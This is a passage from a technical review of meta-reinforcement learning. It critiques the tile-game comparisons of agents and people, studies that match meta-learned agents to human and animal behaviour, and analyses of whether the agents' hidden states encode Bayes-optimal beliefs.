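Kumar and colleagues largely concede the point. They write that the board-making network has biases, which they wanted the controls to contain, and that these biases may make the controls easier for agents than for people. In the first study, they had already described the controls as easier for other networks to learn, and considered this a finding in its own right. They also stress, correctly, that making boards and playing the game are separate procedures, but the two can still share a bias.

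The objection most weakens claims about the agents' skill on the controls. It explains less well why people beat the LSTM agent on rule-generated boards for five rules, since no neural network made those boards, and it does not explain the clicks on impossible tiles.

### What the three matched statistics miss

Kumar and colleagues compared each control set with its rule on the same three statistics as before, which cover single tiles, neighbouring pairs and groups of three. The sets did not differ significantly except in two cases, one for pyramid and one for symmetry, both on the pair or group statistics. Even where the averages on these statistics are similar, the two distributions could still differ in other ways.

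An invented example shows how much the check can miss. A board has a 3×3 pattern in its top-left corner and a copy of it in the bottom-right corner. Flipping the copy across the board's top-left to bottom-right diagonal doesn't change the number of red tiles. It doesn't change the numbers of matching pairs and groups of three either, because the flip preserves which tiles are neighbours and the two patterns are too far apart to share a pair or a group. But the second pattern is no longer a copy unless the original was symmetric about that diagonal, which is true of only 64 of the 512 possible patterns. A board that breaks the copy rule can therefore match one that obeys it on all three statistics.

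Kumar and colleagues reply that the statistics are only a sanity check. They rely on the board-making networks for a closer match, and report that these networks typically reached 95–99% accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret because the networks had to reproduce the whole board, including the 48 tiles they could see. If accuracy counts all 49 tiles, a network that copied the visible tiles and always got the hidden one wrong would score 98%.

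The mismatch matters because any difference between the two sets could produce the effect, including how compact the shapes are or how varied the boards are. The flipped pattern suggests a cleaner control for the copy rule. Researchers could replace the second pattern with an unrelated one that has exactly the same three statistics, and they wouldn't need a neural network to do it.

### Test boards from very small families

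Some rules also generate very few boards, a difficulty the published discussion doesn't raise. A pyramid with a base of seven tiles fits on the board in one position, one with a base of five in at most 15, and one with a base of three in at most 30. With four orientations of each, there are at most 184 pyramid boards. If the 24 that people and agents played were all different, training left out at least 13% of the pyramid boards. The agent would have trained on each remaining board more than 10,000 times on average.

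An agent that learned exactly which pyramids occurred in training would therefore treat the test boards as impossible, and might click a tile outside the pyramid because a training board had red there. That click would break the rule, but the error would come from the test's design. The cross-tests could have a related problem, because a control board that fits the rule may be identical to a training board, while the rule-generated test boards never are.

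This can't be the whole explanation. The copy rule generates tens of thousands of boards, so leaving out 24 makes almost no difference, yet the agent did much worse on copy boards than on their controls. The rectangle rule generates a fairly small family of at most 784 boards, yet the agent did better on those than on their controls. The explanation is still a reason to trust the copy result more than the pyramid result.

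### A lifetime of experience against none

The participants were adults who had seen rectangles, crosses and mirror images all their lives, whereas the agents started with random weights and saw only coloured tiles. The instructions also told the participants to expect patterns.

Kumar and colleagues accept that prior knowledge may explain part of people's advantage, and give the concept of a rectangle as an example. Their claim is about whether training on rule-generated tasks is enough to give a network a similar advantage, so the unequal starting points are part of the design. In the first study, they said that a simple architecture might acquire this bias through meta-learning in a rich enough environment, though it might need an impractical amount of data. Other experiments try to supply some of the missing experience by also training agents on language.

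This reply defends the conclusion about the agents but leaves the conclusion about people less secure. Someone could do well on rectangle boards by recognising a familiar shape, without inferring the rule. Familiarity helps less with the copy rule, because the 3×3 pattern is random and only the repetition is predictable. People's lead on copy boards is therefore better evidence that they use rules than their lead on rectangle boards is.

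People's lack of practice may matter more on the controls than on the rule-generated boards. Kumar and colleagues cite Maheu, Meyniel and Dehaene (2022), who found that people learn rules from a few examples and statistics from many. Twenty-four boards may be enough for a person to spot a rule but too few to learn the statistics of a control set. A test with thousands of control boards per person would show whether people can catch up.

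### A test of learned expectations more than memory

A further objection, original to this report, is that the game makes little use of RL²'s ability to adapt through its hidden state, because revealed tiles stay in view. The transformer and CoRelNet could play with only the current board as input and no memory of earlier steps.

A player mostly needs to predict well which tiles are red from those already visible. An agent learns to do this during meta-training, and what it learns is stored in its weights. The experiment is therefore good evidence about which regularities a network picks up from a family of tasks, but weak evidence about how well a recurrent network gathers and combines information within a new task.

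People can also use a rule they notice on one test board to help them on the next, but the agent can't, because its weights are frozen and it is reset before each board.

Kumar and colleagues do not discuss memory, but they explain that each board counts as a task because its arrangement of red tiles determines which clicks earn a reward. By that definition the game is meta-reinforcement learning, even though it requires little memory. The game would be a stricter test of the agent's recurrent part if each tile turned white again shortly after a click, because the agent would then have to keep track of the board in its hidden state.

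## Studies in which trained agents behave like people or animals

In the tile game, people did best on boards that followed a rule, while most agents did not. In other tasks, researchers have found that recurrent meta-learned agents behave much like people, monkeys or mice, and have used the agents to model how people and these animals adapt. How much we can conclude from such a match depends on what the researchers compared.

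The repeat-or-switch rule from the theory section illustrates this. In the four-pull bandit, a player who follows the rule scores within about 1% of the optimal player and makes the same choice on 23 of 24 pulls on average, if both break ties the same way. The two players are easier to tell apart by the rule-follower's errors, which are all needless switches after a failure, and in longer episodes, where the rule-follower falls further behind.

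Similar average scores are weak evidence that a trained agent uses the same strategy as a person or animal. The evidence is much stronger if they make similar errors, or if the agent's behaviour correctly predicts what the person or animal does in new conditions.

### A theory of the prefrontal cortex

*Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick, 2018) proposes that part of the brain works like RL². The theory has three assumptions. First, the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, forms a recurrent network with the deeper structures connected to it. Second, the chemical messenger dopamine slowly adjusts the network's connections by carrying a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. Third, animals face a series of related tasks. Under these conditions, slow learning through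 dopamine should produce a second, faster learning procedure in the network's activity.

The researchers ran six simulations with an LSTM network whose weights stayed fixed during the tests. They checked whether the network reproduced the general patterns found in published experiments, without fitting it to the data. In one experiment, monkeys chose between two targets whose chances of giving juice changed from time to time. The monkeys divided their choices roughly in proportion to the rewards from each target. The network did the same, even with payoff settings that were left out of its training.

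In another experiment, people adjusted their estimates faster when payoff probabilities were changing than when they were stable. The network did the same, as did the one from 2016. About 37% of its units tracked how changeable the payoffs were. However, a Bayesian model had already shown this pattern, so the match isn't evidence for a recurrent network over other ways of learning well.

The network also reproduced the learning curves of Harlow's monkeys in the object-choice task. The published curves average only the 14 of 50 networks that reached the highest possible performance, so they do not show how a typical network improves.

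In one task, only one of two targets gave a reward at any time, and the rewarded target sometimes switched. After monkeys discovered a switch at one target, their dopamine response to the other changed before they had tried it again. The network's prediction error changed in the same way, because the network predicts rewards from a hidden state that already reflects the switch. The match was imperfect because the monkeys' dopamine response was weaker for a change they had inferred than for one they had experienced. The network also showed signs of planning in the two-step task, a standard test for model-based behaviour.

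In an older experiment, researchers blocked dopamine while animals received food from one lever, and the animals chose that lever less often. The usual explanation is that dopamine changes the connections between neurons. In their last simulation, Wang and colleagues gave their network the prediction error as an input, in place of the reward, and then artificially lowered that error. The network's preference shifted although its weights were fixed, so a change in activity could also explain the animals' behaviour.

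The theory still depends on the assumption that dopamine signals a reward prediction error. Jensen (2023) notes in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* that recent findings have challenged the simple version of this account.

### Blocking synaptic change in mice

Even if an animal behaves like a trained agent, its behaviour can't show whether it learns quickly through brain activity or through rapid changes in the connections between its neurons. In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) tested this in mice by interfering with the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex.

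The mice licked one of two spouts for water. On each trial, the apparatus loaded the two spouts with probabilities of either 0.6 and 0.1 or 0.525 and 0.175. These probabilities changed every 60 to 80 trials without warning. A loaded spout stayed loaded until the mouse licked it. Over many sessions, the mice became better at choosing the side that had recently given more water.

In three experiments, Hattori and colleagues separated learning across sessions from learning within a session:

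1. They used a light-activated protein to block the strengthening of synapses, the connections between neurons, after every choice for 30 sessions. The five treated mice started out level with five control mice, but then learned more slowly and were still behind in the last ten sessions.
2. They applied the same treatment to five mice that were already experts, on alternate sessions. It made no detectable difference to the mice's choices.
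3. They briefly silenced the orbitofrontal cortex in expert mice before about 13% of choices. Past rewards then had little influence on those choices.

These results fit RL², in which slow learning occurs through weight changes and fast learning through activity. They are stronger evidence for the theory than similar behaviour alone, because the researchers changed each process separately. But the treatment did not block every form of synaptic change, so other forms may still contribute to learning within a session.

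The third experiment also leaves open where the brain stores the memory of recent rewards. The mice largely resumed using their reward history on the trials after the silencing. If only the orbitofrontal cortex had held that history, silencing it should have erased the memory for later trials too. Other regions may therefore also store it, and Hattori and colleagues suggest that other areas help maintain the values of the two sides.

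They also trained five recurrent networks on the same task. Both mice and networks learned to follow recent rewards, but the networks also learned to alternate between the sides whatever the outcome. Alternating pays because unvisited spouts stay loaded. Suppose a player has just emptied the poorer spout in the 0.525 and 0.175 setting, then chooses the richer one three times. On the next trial, the poorer spout holds water with probability

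$$1-(1-0.175)^4\approx 0.54,$$

slightly more than the richer spout's 0.525. The mice did not exploit this. Mice and networks therefore had similar learning curves but different strategies.

Researchers are still studying meta-learning in the prefrontal cortex, for example in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* (Sun, Comrie and colleagues, 2026).

### Matching people's individual choices

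People often play even simple bandits suboptimally, so a well-trained RL² agent may perform too well to model them accurately. In *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, Binz and Schulz (2022) therefore limited how much information the agent's weights could hold. They called the resulting agent resource-rational RL², or RR-RL².

Its training replaces each fixed weight with a range of possible values. If $q$ is the resulting distribution over the weights $W$, and $p$ is a default distribution, training solves

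$$\max_q\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}\big[q(W)\,\|\,p(W)\big]\le C,$$

where $H$ is the number of pulls. The KL term measures how much information it takes to specify the weights, given the default. A small limit $C$ forces the agent to use a simple strategy, while a large one lets it come closer to optimal play.

Binz and Schulz compared the agent with existing records of 44 people, each of whom had played 20 two-armed bandits of ten pulls. The main rival was a "hybrid" model that gives the probability of choosing the first arm as

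$$\Phi\!\left(w_1V+w_2\,RU+w_3\frac{V}{TU}\right).$$

$V$ is the difference between the arms' estimated payoffs, $RU$ is the difference between those estimates' uncertainties, and $TU$ is their total uncertainty. $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability. The three fitted weights determine how strongly the model favours the arm with the higher estimated payoff, how strongly it favours the less familiar arm, and how much more randomly it chooses when total uncertainty is high.

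To compare the models, they used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

$$\mathrm{BIC}=k\ln n-2\ln L.$$

Here $k$ is the number of fitted parameters, $n$ is the number of choices, and $L$ is the probability the model gives to people's choices. Lower values are better. RR-RL² scored 5,562.63, compared with 6,158.91 for the hybrid model, and was the best model for 32 of the 44 people.

RR-RL² fits people's choices convincingly better than the hybrid model overall, but the difference per choice is small. RR-RL² has two fitted parameters per person, the limit $C$ and an error rate, while the hybrid model has three. If the published totals add up one BIC value per person, the extra parameter accounts for $44\ln 200\approx 233$ of the 596 points between the models. The remaining 363 points reflect a small difference in how well the models predict choices. The geometric mean probability they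 gave to people's choices was about 75% for RR-RL² and 73% for the hybrid model (calculated for this report).

RR-RL² fitted people's choices better than plain RL². It has a limit that plain RL² lacks, and Binz and Schulz chose the value of that limit separately for each person.

### Errors and changes with age

Binz and Schulz also tested whether lowering or raising the limit would reproduce known differences between groups of people. In the Iowa Gambling Task, a person makes 100 choices among four options. Two options pay 100 per choice but carry penalties averaging 125, so they lose 25 per choice on average. The other two pay 50 per choice with penalties averaging 25, so they gain 25 on average. Healthy people learn to prefer the second pair. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, keep choosing the losing options more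 than half the time.

When its resource limit was low enough, RR-RL² made the same error as the patients, choosing the losing options more than half the time. This is a more informative match than a low score alone, because a player choosing at random would pick those options only half the time. Binz and Schulz suggest that an agent with few resources learns the constant gain, which is easy to estimate, and neglects the irregular penalty. However, the patients had faced only one such task, so they had to invent a family of similar tasks for training, and the result may depend on that choice.

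The other test used data from 147 people aged 12 to 28. They played bandit games with four set choices followed by either one or six free ones. Older participants were more likely to explore the arm they had seen less often when the game was longer. When participants had seen both arms equally often, their tendency to choose the worse-looking one in longer games did not change with age.

As its limit rose, RR-RL² showed the same two patterns, but its exploration of the less familiar arm changed only about half as much as people's did. Training the agent on noisier rewards reduced this difference but did not eliminate it. People also chose worse-looking arms more often than the agent did, regardless of the length of the game.

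These tests go beyond fitting choices because the researchers did not adjust the agent to the patients or the adolescents. However, they retrained it for each task, and each task had different participants. A stricter test would estimate a person's limit from one task and use it to predict that person's choices in another.

### When people stop to think

A standard RL² agent acts immediately at every step, so it can't be used to explain why people pause before some choices. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) gave a recurrent agent the option to plan before moving.

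Ninety-four people played in 4×4 mazes with visible walls and a hidden goal. They had 20 seconds per maze to reach the goal as many times as possible, and reappeared somewhere else each time they reached it. The trained agent played under the same time limit. A move took 400 milliseconds, while a "rollout", in which the agent imagined up to eight moves and received the result as a new input, took 120 milliseconds. A rollout was therefore worthwhile if it saved more than 0.3 of a move on average.

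The agent had a built-in ability to imagine sequences of moves, called rollouts, but it had to learn when to use them. It used rollouts more often at the start of a route and far from the goal, where people also paused longer. Preventing rollouts lowered its score, and so did shifting the same number of rollouts to random times.

To compare people and agents more closely, Jensen and colleagues made five trained agents follow each person's actual route and recorded how likely the agents were to think at each step. These are the average correlations with people's thinking times, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

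| Predictor of a person's thinking time | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Distance to the goal | 0.272 |
| Agent's probability of thinking | 0.186 |
| Agent's probability of thinking, after allowing for distance | 0.070 |

All three correlations are reliably above zero. But distance to the goal predicts thinking times better than the agent does, and the agent adds little to the prediction once distance is known. The study is therefore good evidence that people think more where thinking is useful, but much weaker evidence that they decide when to think in the way the agent does.

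Jensen and colleagues also compared the rollouts with recordings from rats. When a rat pauses in a maze, cells in its hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, sometimes become active in an order that traces a possible route. These "replays" tended to avoid walls and reach the goal, as the agent's rollouts did. Rats were more likely to start along a replayed route if that route led to the goal. This doesn't establish that the replay caused the choice, since the rat may already have been inclined to go that way.

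People could play the game after reading instructions, while each agent needed eight million practice episodes to behave similarly.

### What a good fit can establish

In *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) review this field and argue that psychologists should use meta-learned models more widely. One reason they give is that a network can learn to imitate Bayesian inference, so a meta-learned model can explain any behaviour that a Bayesian model can.

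Their example is a newly discovered insect. Suppose average lengths across species are centred on 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and individuals within a species vary with a standard deviation of 2 cm. After seeing insects of 16, 12 and 15 cm, Bayes' rule predicts a length of

$$\frac{10/3^2+(16+12+15)/2^2}{1/3^2+3/2^2}\approx 13.8\text{ cm}$$

for the next one. A network trained on many imaginary species gives almost the same answer. A person who also said 13.8 would match the formula and the network equally well, so the answer could not show which of the two better describes the person's thinking.

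This flexibility is useful for building models but makes a good fit less informative. Binz and colleagues distinguish between using meta-learning to study how people become better learners over time and using it only to produce a learning procedure to compare with people's behaviour. The bandit results of Binz and Schulz mainly support the second use. They suggest that people explore as a player with limited resources would, but not that people acquired this behaviour through anything like meta-training. The mouse experiments are better evidence for the first use, because researchers tracked how the animals' learning improved and also interfered with that learning.

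Binz and colleagues also argue that meta-learned models have advantages over Bayesian ones. They can handle problems where exact Bayesian calculation is impractical or where no one can write down the necessary probabilities, and they let researchers limit a model's computational resources or build in facts about the brain. Predictions that depend on those limits or facts test the models best, because a standard Bayesian model would not make them.

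### Why the tile boards might be different

The tasks in these studies differ from the tile game in several ways:

| Task | What the player has to infer | Main addition to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandits | Two average payoffs | A limit on information, fitted to each person |
| Two water spouts | Which spout is richer now, and whether the other is likely to be loaded | None |
| Mazes | One goal position | The ability to imagine moves |
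| Tile boards | The colours of 48 tiles, often generated by a rule | A convolutional layer in some agents |

None of the studies tested why agents resemble people in some tasks and not in others, so the explanations below are conjecture.

The agents played almost optimally even though each trained on at most 3% of the roughly 270 million possible mazes, so the size of the task family alone doesn't seem to matter much. The walls are visible, so each maze hides only the goal, and this smaller amount of hidden information may help.

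Rules probably matter more. In an ordinary bandit task, the best strategy is to track rewards, so people's ability to recognise abstract rules gives them no advantage. Some of the other tasks do contain a rule. In the monkeys' reversal task, for example, choosing one target starts being rewarded when choosing the other stops being rewarded, and a network can learn this as a simple correlation between two outcomes. But on a copy board, the rule links tiles that are far apart, so a player who relies on local patterns will miss it.

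Changes to the agent may also explain some of the agreement between agents and people. Binz and Schulz matched people's choices by fitting a limit on the agent's resources to each person, whereas Kumar and colleagues did not adjust their tile agents to resemble people. Binz and Schulz suggest that such limits could lead to strategies that work across many kinds of task. If so, a limited agent might learn the tile rules more readily, because a rule can describe many boards compactly. But it might equally use an even simpler strategy, such as clicking next to red tiles.

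Finally, the agents may match people and animals partly because the tests were less demanding. The tile agents also looked competent until Kumar and colleagues compared their performance on rule-generated boards and matched controls, and the studies in this section had no such controls. The water-spout task came closest to having one, by accident, because it contained a statistical regularity that the networks used and the mice ignored. Researchers could test this explanation by training networks and mice on two versions of that task, one in which unvisited spouts stay loaded and one in which they don't. If only the networks change their strategy between versions, that would suggest that networks and mice learn different things despite their similar learning curves.

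## Inside the network: hidden states compared with the optimal learner's beliefs

A network that plays as well as a Bayes-optimal agent may still be using a different strategy. Researchers can read the network's whole hidden state at every step. In a few simple tasks, they also know exactly what an optimal agent would remember after any history, so they can check whether the hidden state holds the same information.

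### Comparing two state machines

With its weights frozen, a recurrent network is a state machine. It starts in a fixed state, and two fixed functions determine what happens after each input $x_t$:

$$s_t=g(x_t,s_{t-1}),\qquad y_t=f(x_t,s_{t-1}).$$

Here $s_t$ is the hidden state and $y_t$ is the output. A Bayes-optimal agent has the same form. In the coin-prediction task from the theory section, its state is the numbers of heads and tails so far. The function $g$ adds one to the count for the latest outcome, and $f$ converts the counts into a probability of heads.

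Mikulik and colleagues compared the two kinds of machine with a test from theoretical computer science. A machine $M$ simulates a machine $N$ if some map $\phi$ from the states of $N$ to the states of $M$ satisfies two conditions for every state $s$ that $N$ reaches and every input $x$:

$$\phi\big(g_N(x,s)\big)=g_M\big(x,\phi(s)\big),\qquad f_N(x,s)=f_M\big(x,\phi(s)\big).$$

The first condition keeps the two machines in step, and the second gives them the same outputs. If each machine simulates the other, they are computationally equivalent. Real networks never match exactly, so the researchers measured how far they fell short:

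1. Give both machines the same inputs and record their states.
2. Train a small separate network to act as $\phi$, predicting the state of $M$ from the state of $N$.
3. On new episodes, calculate the state error, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual states of $M$.
4. Put the predicted state into $M$ and compare the result with the output of $N$. The difference is the output error.
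5. Swap the two machines and repeat.

### Why the map can work in only one direction

An optimal predictor is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, because both sequences contain two heads and one tail. Either way, it gives heads a probability of 3/5 on the next toss. A network could make the same predictions but also store the order of the tosses, so that the two sequences leave it in different hidden states.

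When two sequences have the same pair of counts but leave the network in different hidden states, a map from the network's states to the optimal agent's can easily send both hidden states to that pair. The reverse map must fail because it receives only the counts, so it outputs the same hidden state for both sequences, which can't be correct for both.

For example, suppose one hidden unit is 1 if the first toss was heads and 0 if it was tails. Two of the three possible orders of two heads and one tail begin with heads, so the map's best prediction for this unit is 2/3, with a mean squared error of 2/9. The unit never takes the value 2/3, so the network's output from this artificial state may be wrong even though its output is right in every state it enters.

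A network can also pass the state test trivially in either direction. One that only recorded the tosses would pass from network to optimal agent, because the map could compute the number of heads from the record. One whose hidden state never changed would pass from optimal agent to network, because a constant is easy to predict, but its outputs would be poor. Good evidence of equivalence therefore requires low state and output errors in both directions.

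### Near-optimal behaviour with a one-way match

Mikulik and colleagues trained LSTM networks on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, with ten training runs for each task. Every episode lasted 20 steps. The prediction tasks involved coin tosses, draws from three categories, or numbers from exponential or normal distributions. Payoffs were win-or-lose in two of the bandits and normally distributed in the other two.

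The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents, and they still did well when Mikulik and colleagues extended the episodes to 30 steps. The evidence for this match is stronger in the prediction tasks, because there the researchers compared the two agents' probabilities at every step. In the bandits, where several policies can be optimal, they compared only the rewards.

The networks' hidden states mapped well onto the optimal agent's states, with low state and output errors. Mapping in the other direction often produced a substantial output error. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks had not learned a minimal summary of past events and kept details such as their order.

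Some of the output error may come from the way the researchers reduced the network's state before fitting the maps. A bandit network's state consisted of 512 numbers, while the optimal agent's had at most four. The researchers reduced the network's state to as many dimensions as the optimal agent's, keeping the directions in which it varied most. These captured 88–97% of the variation after training. When they put a predicted state back into the network, they set all the other directions to their average values. Even a network that stored only the counts could fail this test if it stored them along a curved surface, because straight axes would miss part of the curve.

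The title *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* accurately describes the agents' behaviour on these tasks, but the evidence about their internal structure supports only the weaker claim that the networks' states contain the information that optimal agents track.

### Why decoding a belief proves little

Many studies test for beliefs by decoding, or training a separate model to predict the belief from the hidden state. This is the same as measuring the state error from the network to the optimal agent. Mikulik and colleagues found that untrained networks often did about as well on this measure as trained ones, particularly in the bandit tasks.

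The optimal learner's beliefs can be decoded even from a recurrent network with random weights, a result attributed to a "reservoir effect". A large network of this kind tends to send every history to a different hidden state, so its state records the full history. After 20 coin tosses there are 1,048,576 possible sequences but only 21 possible counts of heads. A flexible decoder can learn to compute the count from the sequence, but then the decoder computes it rather than the network.

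Comparing trained with untrained networks makes decoding more informative, and so does using a simpler decoder. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, did both. Their recurrent networks learned to predict rewards in a task designed for mice, in which a drop of liquid followed an odour after a variable delay. In a second version of the task, the reward failed to arrive on 10% of trials. The ideal belief covered 25 hidden states, and the decoder could use only weighted sums of the network's activity. This is how much of the variation in the belief it explained:

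| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on every trial | 38% | 61% |
| Reward missing on 10% of trials | 41% | 67% |

Training made the hidden states more like beliefs, but the untrained networks scored about three-fifths as high as the trained ones. Some untrained networks also supported accurate reward predictions. Only the trained networks' activity resembled beliefs in how it changed over time. These networks predicted rewards without choosing actions, so the study bears on meta-reinforcement learning only indirectly.

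Another approach is to follow the same network through training. Lambrechts (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, measured the mutual information between hidden states and beliefs (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other) in networks learning to estimate the value of actions. Mutual information rose for facts that mattered to the best policy and fell for facts that didn't. The fall is the more useful result because a network that recorded everything would not lose irrelevant information. It suggests that training can remove some unnecessary detail, even if it doesn't produce a minimal summary.

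Giving a network the belief as an extra input doesn't settle the question either. Alver and Precup cite an experiment by Humplik and colleagues (2019) in which RL² ended up behaving the same way whether or not it received the output of a separate belief network. Alver and Precup infer that RL² was already estimating the belief, but a network that kept a full record of its experience and learned to act well on it would gain just as little from the extra input.

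### Training an agent to predict what comes next

Kuo and colleagues applied the two-way test to a wider range of tasks, and also asked whether a different training signal would produce more compact beliefs. They used six classes of task:

| Task | What is hidden | What the optimal agent tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit, 40 pulls | Two fixed payoff probabilities | Pulls and rewards for each arm |
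| Dynamic bandit, 300 pulls | Which of two states each arm is in, which can change | Two probabilities |
| Stationary Tiger, 20–30 steps | Which of two doors hides a tiger | One probability |
| Dynamic Tiger, 30–40 steps | The same, but the tiger can move | One probability |
| Oracle bandit, 6 pulls | Which of ten arms pays 5 instead of 1 | Ten probabilities |
| Latent goal cart, 30 steps | Which end of a track is the goal | One probability |

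The dynamic bandit had three settings and each Tiger task had two, which made ten settings in all.

In the Tiger tasks, the agent receives a reward of 10 for opening the treasure door and −100 for opening the tiger's door. Listening gives a reward of −1 and a clue that is right 80% of the time in the easier setting and 70% in the harder one. If the agent assigns probability $p$ to the treasure being behind a door, the expected reward for opening that door is $10p-100(1-p)$, which is positive only when $p$ exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. When the tiger stays in place and clues are 70% accurate, three clues that agree raise $p$ from 50% to 93%. In the dynamic version, the tiger changes doors with probability 0.1 at each step, so clues become less useful over time.

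The RL² agent had a recurrent layer of 256 units, followed by a "bottleneck" of 4 to 16 units from which the rest of the network chose actions. Training on reward adjusted all of its weights. The comparison agent, called the predictive agent below, had the same design plus two small networks that predicted the next observation and the next reward. Its bottleneck described a probability distribution $q_t$ over a few hidden variables $m$. Training increased

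$$\log p(o_{t+1}\mid m,a_t)+\log p(r_{t+1}\mid m,a_t)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q_t(m)\,\|\,q_{t-1}(m)\big],$$

averaged over values of $m$ drawn from $q_t$, with $\beta=0.01$. The first two terms favour accurate predictions of the next observation $o_{t+1}$ and reward $r_{t+1}$. The KL term penalises changes from one step's distribution to the next, so the agent has to justify them with better predictions. Reward trained only the part of the network that chose actions, and had no direct effect on what the recurrent layer stored.

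### Similar returns, different hidden states

Both agents came close to the optimal return in eight of the ten settings. Their bottlenecks nevertheless differed, as these state errors show (multiplied by 100, for a selection of settings):

| Task | RL², network to optimal | Predictive, network to optimal | RL², optimal to network | Predictive, optimal to network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 5.41 | 1.77 | 5.38 | 0.81 |
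| Dynamic bandit, identical arms | 0.19 | 0.21 | 2.38 | 1.09 |
| Dynamic bandit, different payoffs | 0.34 | 0.93 | 3.49 | 1.45 |
| Stationary Tiger, 80% clues | 0.08 | 0.31 | 8.04 | 2.92 |
| Dynamic Tiger, 80% clues | 0.04 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 1.78 |
| Oracle bandit | 6.45 | 0.08 | 51.29 | 2.33 |
| Latent goal cart | 2.35 | 0.24 | 30.51 | 13.16 |

In the mapping from optimal agent to network, the predictive agent had the lower error in every row, so its bottleneck kept less information beyond the belief, which decoding alone would not have shown. In the mapping from network to optimal agent, RL² had an equal or lower error in four of the seven rows, although some of those differences are small. According to one of the paper's figure captions, the predictive agent had the lowest errors in both directions on all the dynamic bandits, but the detailed results contradict this.

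RL² had a bottleneck of the same size, so having a bottleneck doesn't explain the difference. The predictive agent's recurrent layer still held plenty of unnecessary detail, which its bottleneck largely removed. On the ordinary two-armed bandit, the error in mapping from the optimal agent to the recurrent layer was 21.37 for the predictive agent and 11.43 for RL².

Mean squared error also depends on the scale of the states. Mikulik and colleagues standardised their states before comparing them, but Kuo and colleagues don't mention doing so. If they didn't standardise, part of the gap between the agents could come from a difference in scale.

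### Where only the predictive agent reached the optimum

RL² fell short of the optimal return on the oracle bandit and on the dynamic Tiger with 70% clues. In the oracle bandit, which resembles Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed task, the reward from the eleventh arm shows which other arm gives a reward of 5. A reward of 0.3, for example, means that it is arm 3. RL² learned to pull the eleventh arm first, but didn't use the information consistently afterwards. Wang and colleagues' network had succeeded on their version, but Kuo and colleagues explain that it received the clue in a more structured format, whereas RL² had only the size of the reward.

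Kuo and colleagues suggest that poor representations contributed to RL²'s failure, but the failure could also have contributed to the poor representations. An agent that hasn't yet learned to act on a clue gains nothing by remembering it, so training on reward alone does little to teach it the right belief. Prediction training avoids this problem because remembering the clue immediately improves the agent's predictions of each arm's reward. The result is good evidence that the extra training signal helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the representation.

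### What the ablations add

In an ablation, researchers remove or change one part of a system to find out what it contributes. Kuo and colleagues tried two changes to the predictive agent.

First, they removed the KL term, and the match with the optimal agent became worse on most tasks. On the oracle bandit, the state error from optimal agent to network rose only slightly, from 2.33 to 2.64. But the state error from network to optimal agent rose from 0.08 to 24.4, so the bottleneck had lost much of the belief. The output error from optimal agent to network also rose, from 3.26 to 59.34. This is close to a network with a constant hidden state, which is easy to predict but useless for choosing actions. On the dynamic bandit with identical arms, however, the state error from optimal agent to network was lower without the KL term.

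Second, they trained the recurrent layer on the reward signal as well as the prediction signal. This slightly reduced errors on the ordinary two-armed bandit but brought no general improvement. Training on prediction alone was therefore enough to produce the belief-like bottleneck.

Kuo and colleagues also varied the size of the bottleneck on the oracle bandit. With one or two dimensions, the agent performed poorly and its states didn't match the beliefs. The match was good at larger sizes, up to the maximum of 32, so the result doesn't depend on choosing exactly the right size.

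### Do better beliefs lead to better generalisation?

In one of two generalisation tests, Kuo and colleagues trained both agents on the dynamic Tiger with 70% clues and tested them on 80% clues without further training. The predictive agent scored −15.94, near the optimum, and RL² scored −25.56.

This is weaker evidence about generalisation than it seems. The training task was the hardest Tiger setting, where RL² had already fallen short of the optimum, so its low score on the changed task may reflect that earlier shortfall. The change also made the clues more reliable, so an agent that kept updating as if they were right 70% of the time would be too cautious. On this task, excess caution reduces reward much less than opening the wrong door does.

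The scores also don't show which strategies the agents used. Kuo and colleagues' task description gives a discount factor of 0.95. If the published scores use it, an agent that listened at every step and never opened a door would score about −15.7 in a 30-step episode and −17.4 in a 40-step one (calculated for this report). The predictive agent could therefore have earned its score without using its belief about the tiger. RL² must have lost points by opening doors when it should have kept listening.

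In the other test, both agents trained on oracle bandits whose target was always one of arms 1 to 5, then continued training on bandits whose target was one of arms 6 to 10. The predictive agent learned the new version faster. Because the weights kept changing, the test measures how quickly an agent can be retrained, not how quickly it adapts with frozen weights. The test also uses the other task on which RL² had failed to reach the optimum.

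The results are consistent with the idea that compact beliefs help an agent to generalise, but also with the simpler explanation that the predictive agent had learned the training tasks better. A clearer test would start with a task that both agents play optimally but with different hidden states. For example, researchers could train them on the dynamic Tiger with clues that are correct 80% of the time, then test them with clues that are correct only 70% of the time. An agent that overestimated the clues' accuracy would open doors too soon and incur large penalties.

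### How a transformer agent uses its memory

Comparing a network with an optimal agent shows whether the two hold the same information, but not how the network computes its actions. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, investigated how a transformer does this. The transformer learned from examples of the correct action and was given a record of another agent's exploration, whereas RL² learns from rewards and explores for itself. After training, the transformer adapted to new environments with its weights fixed.

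The transformer had to reach a hidden reward in a 5×5 grid or in a branching maze with up to 127 positions. Every test environment had new sensory inputs, so the agent had to work out from the record which positions were connected. In the grid, the agent performed near-maximally after one earlier encounter with the reward. In over 60% of test simulations, compared with 2% expected by chance, the agent also took shortcuts that were missing from the record.

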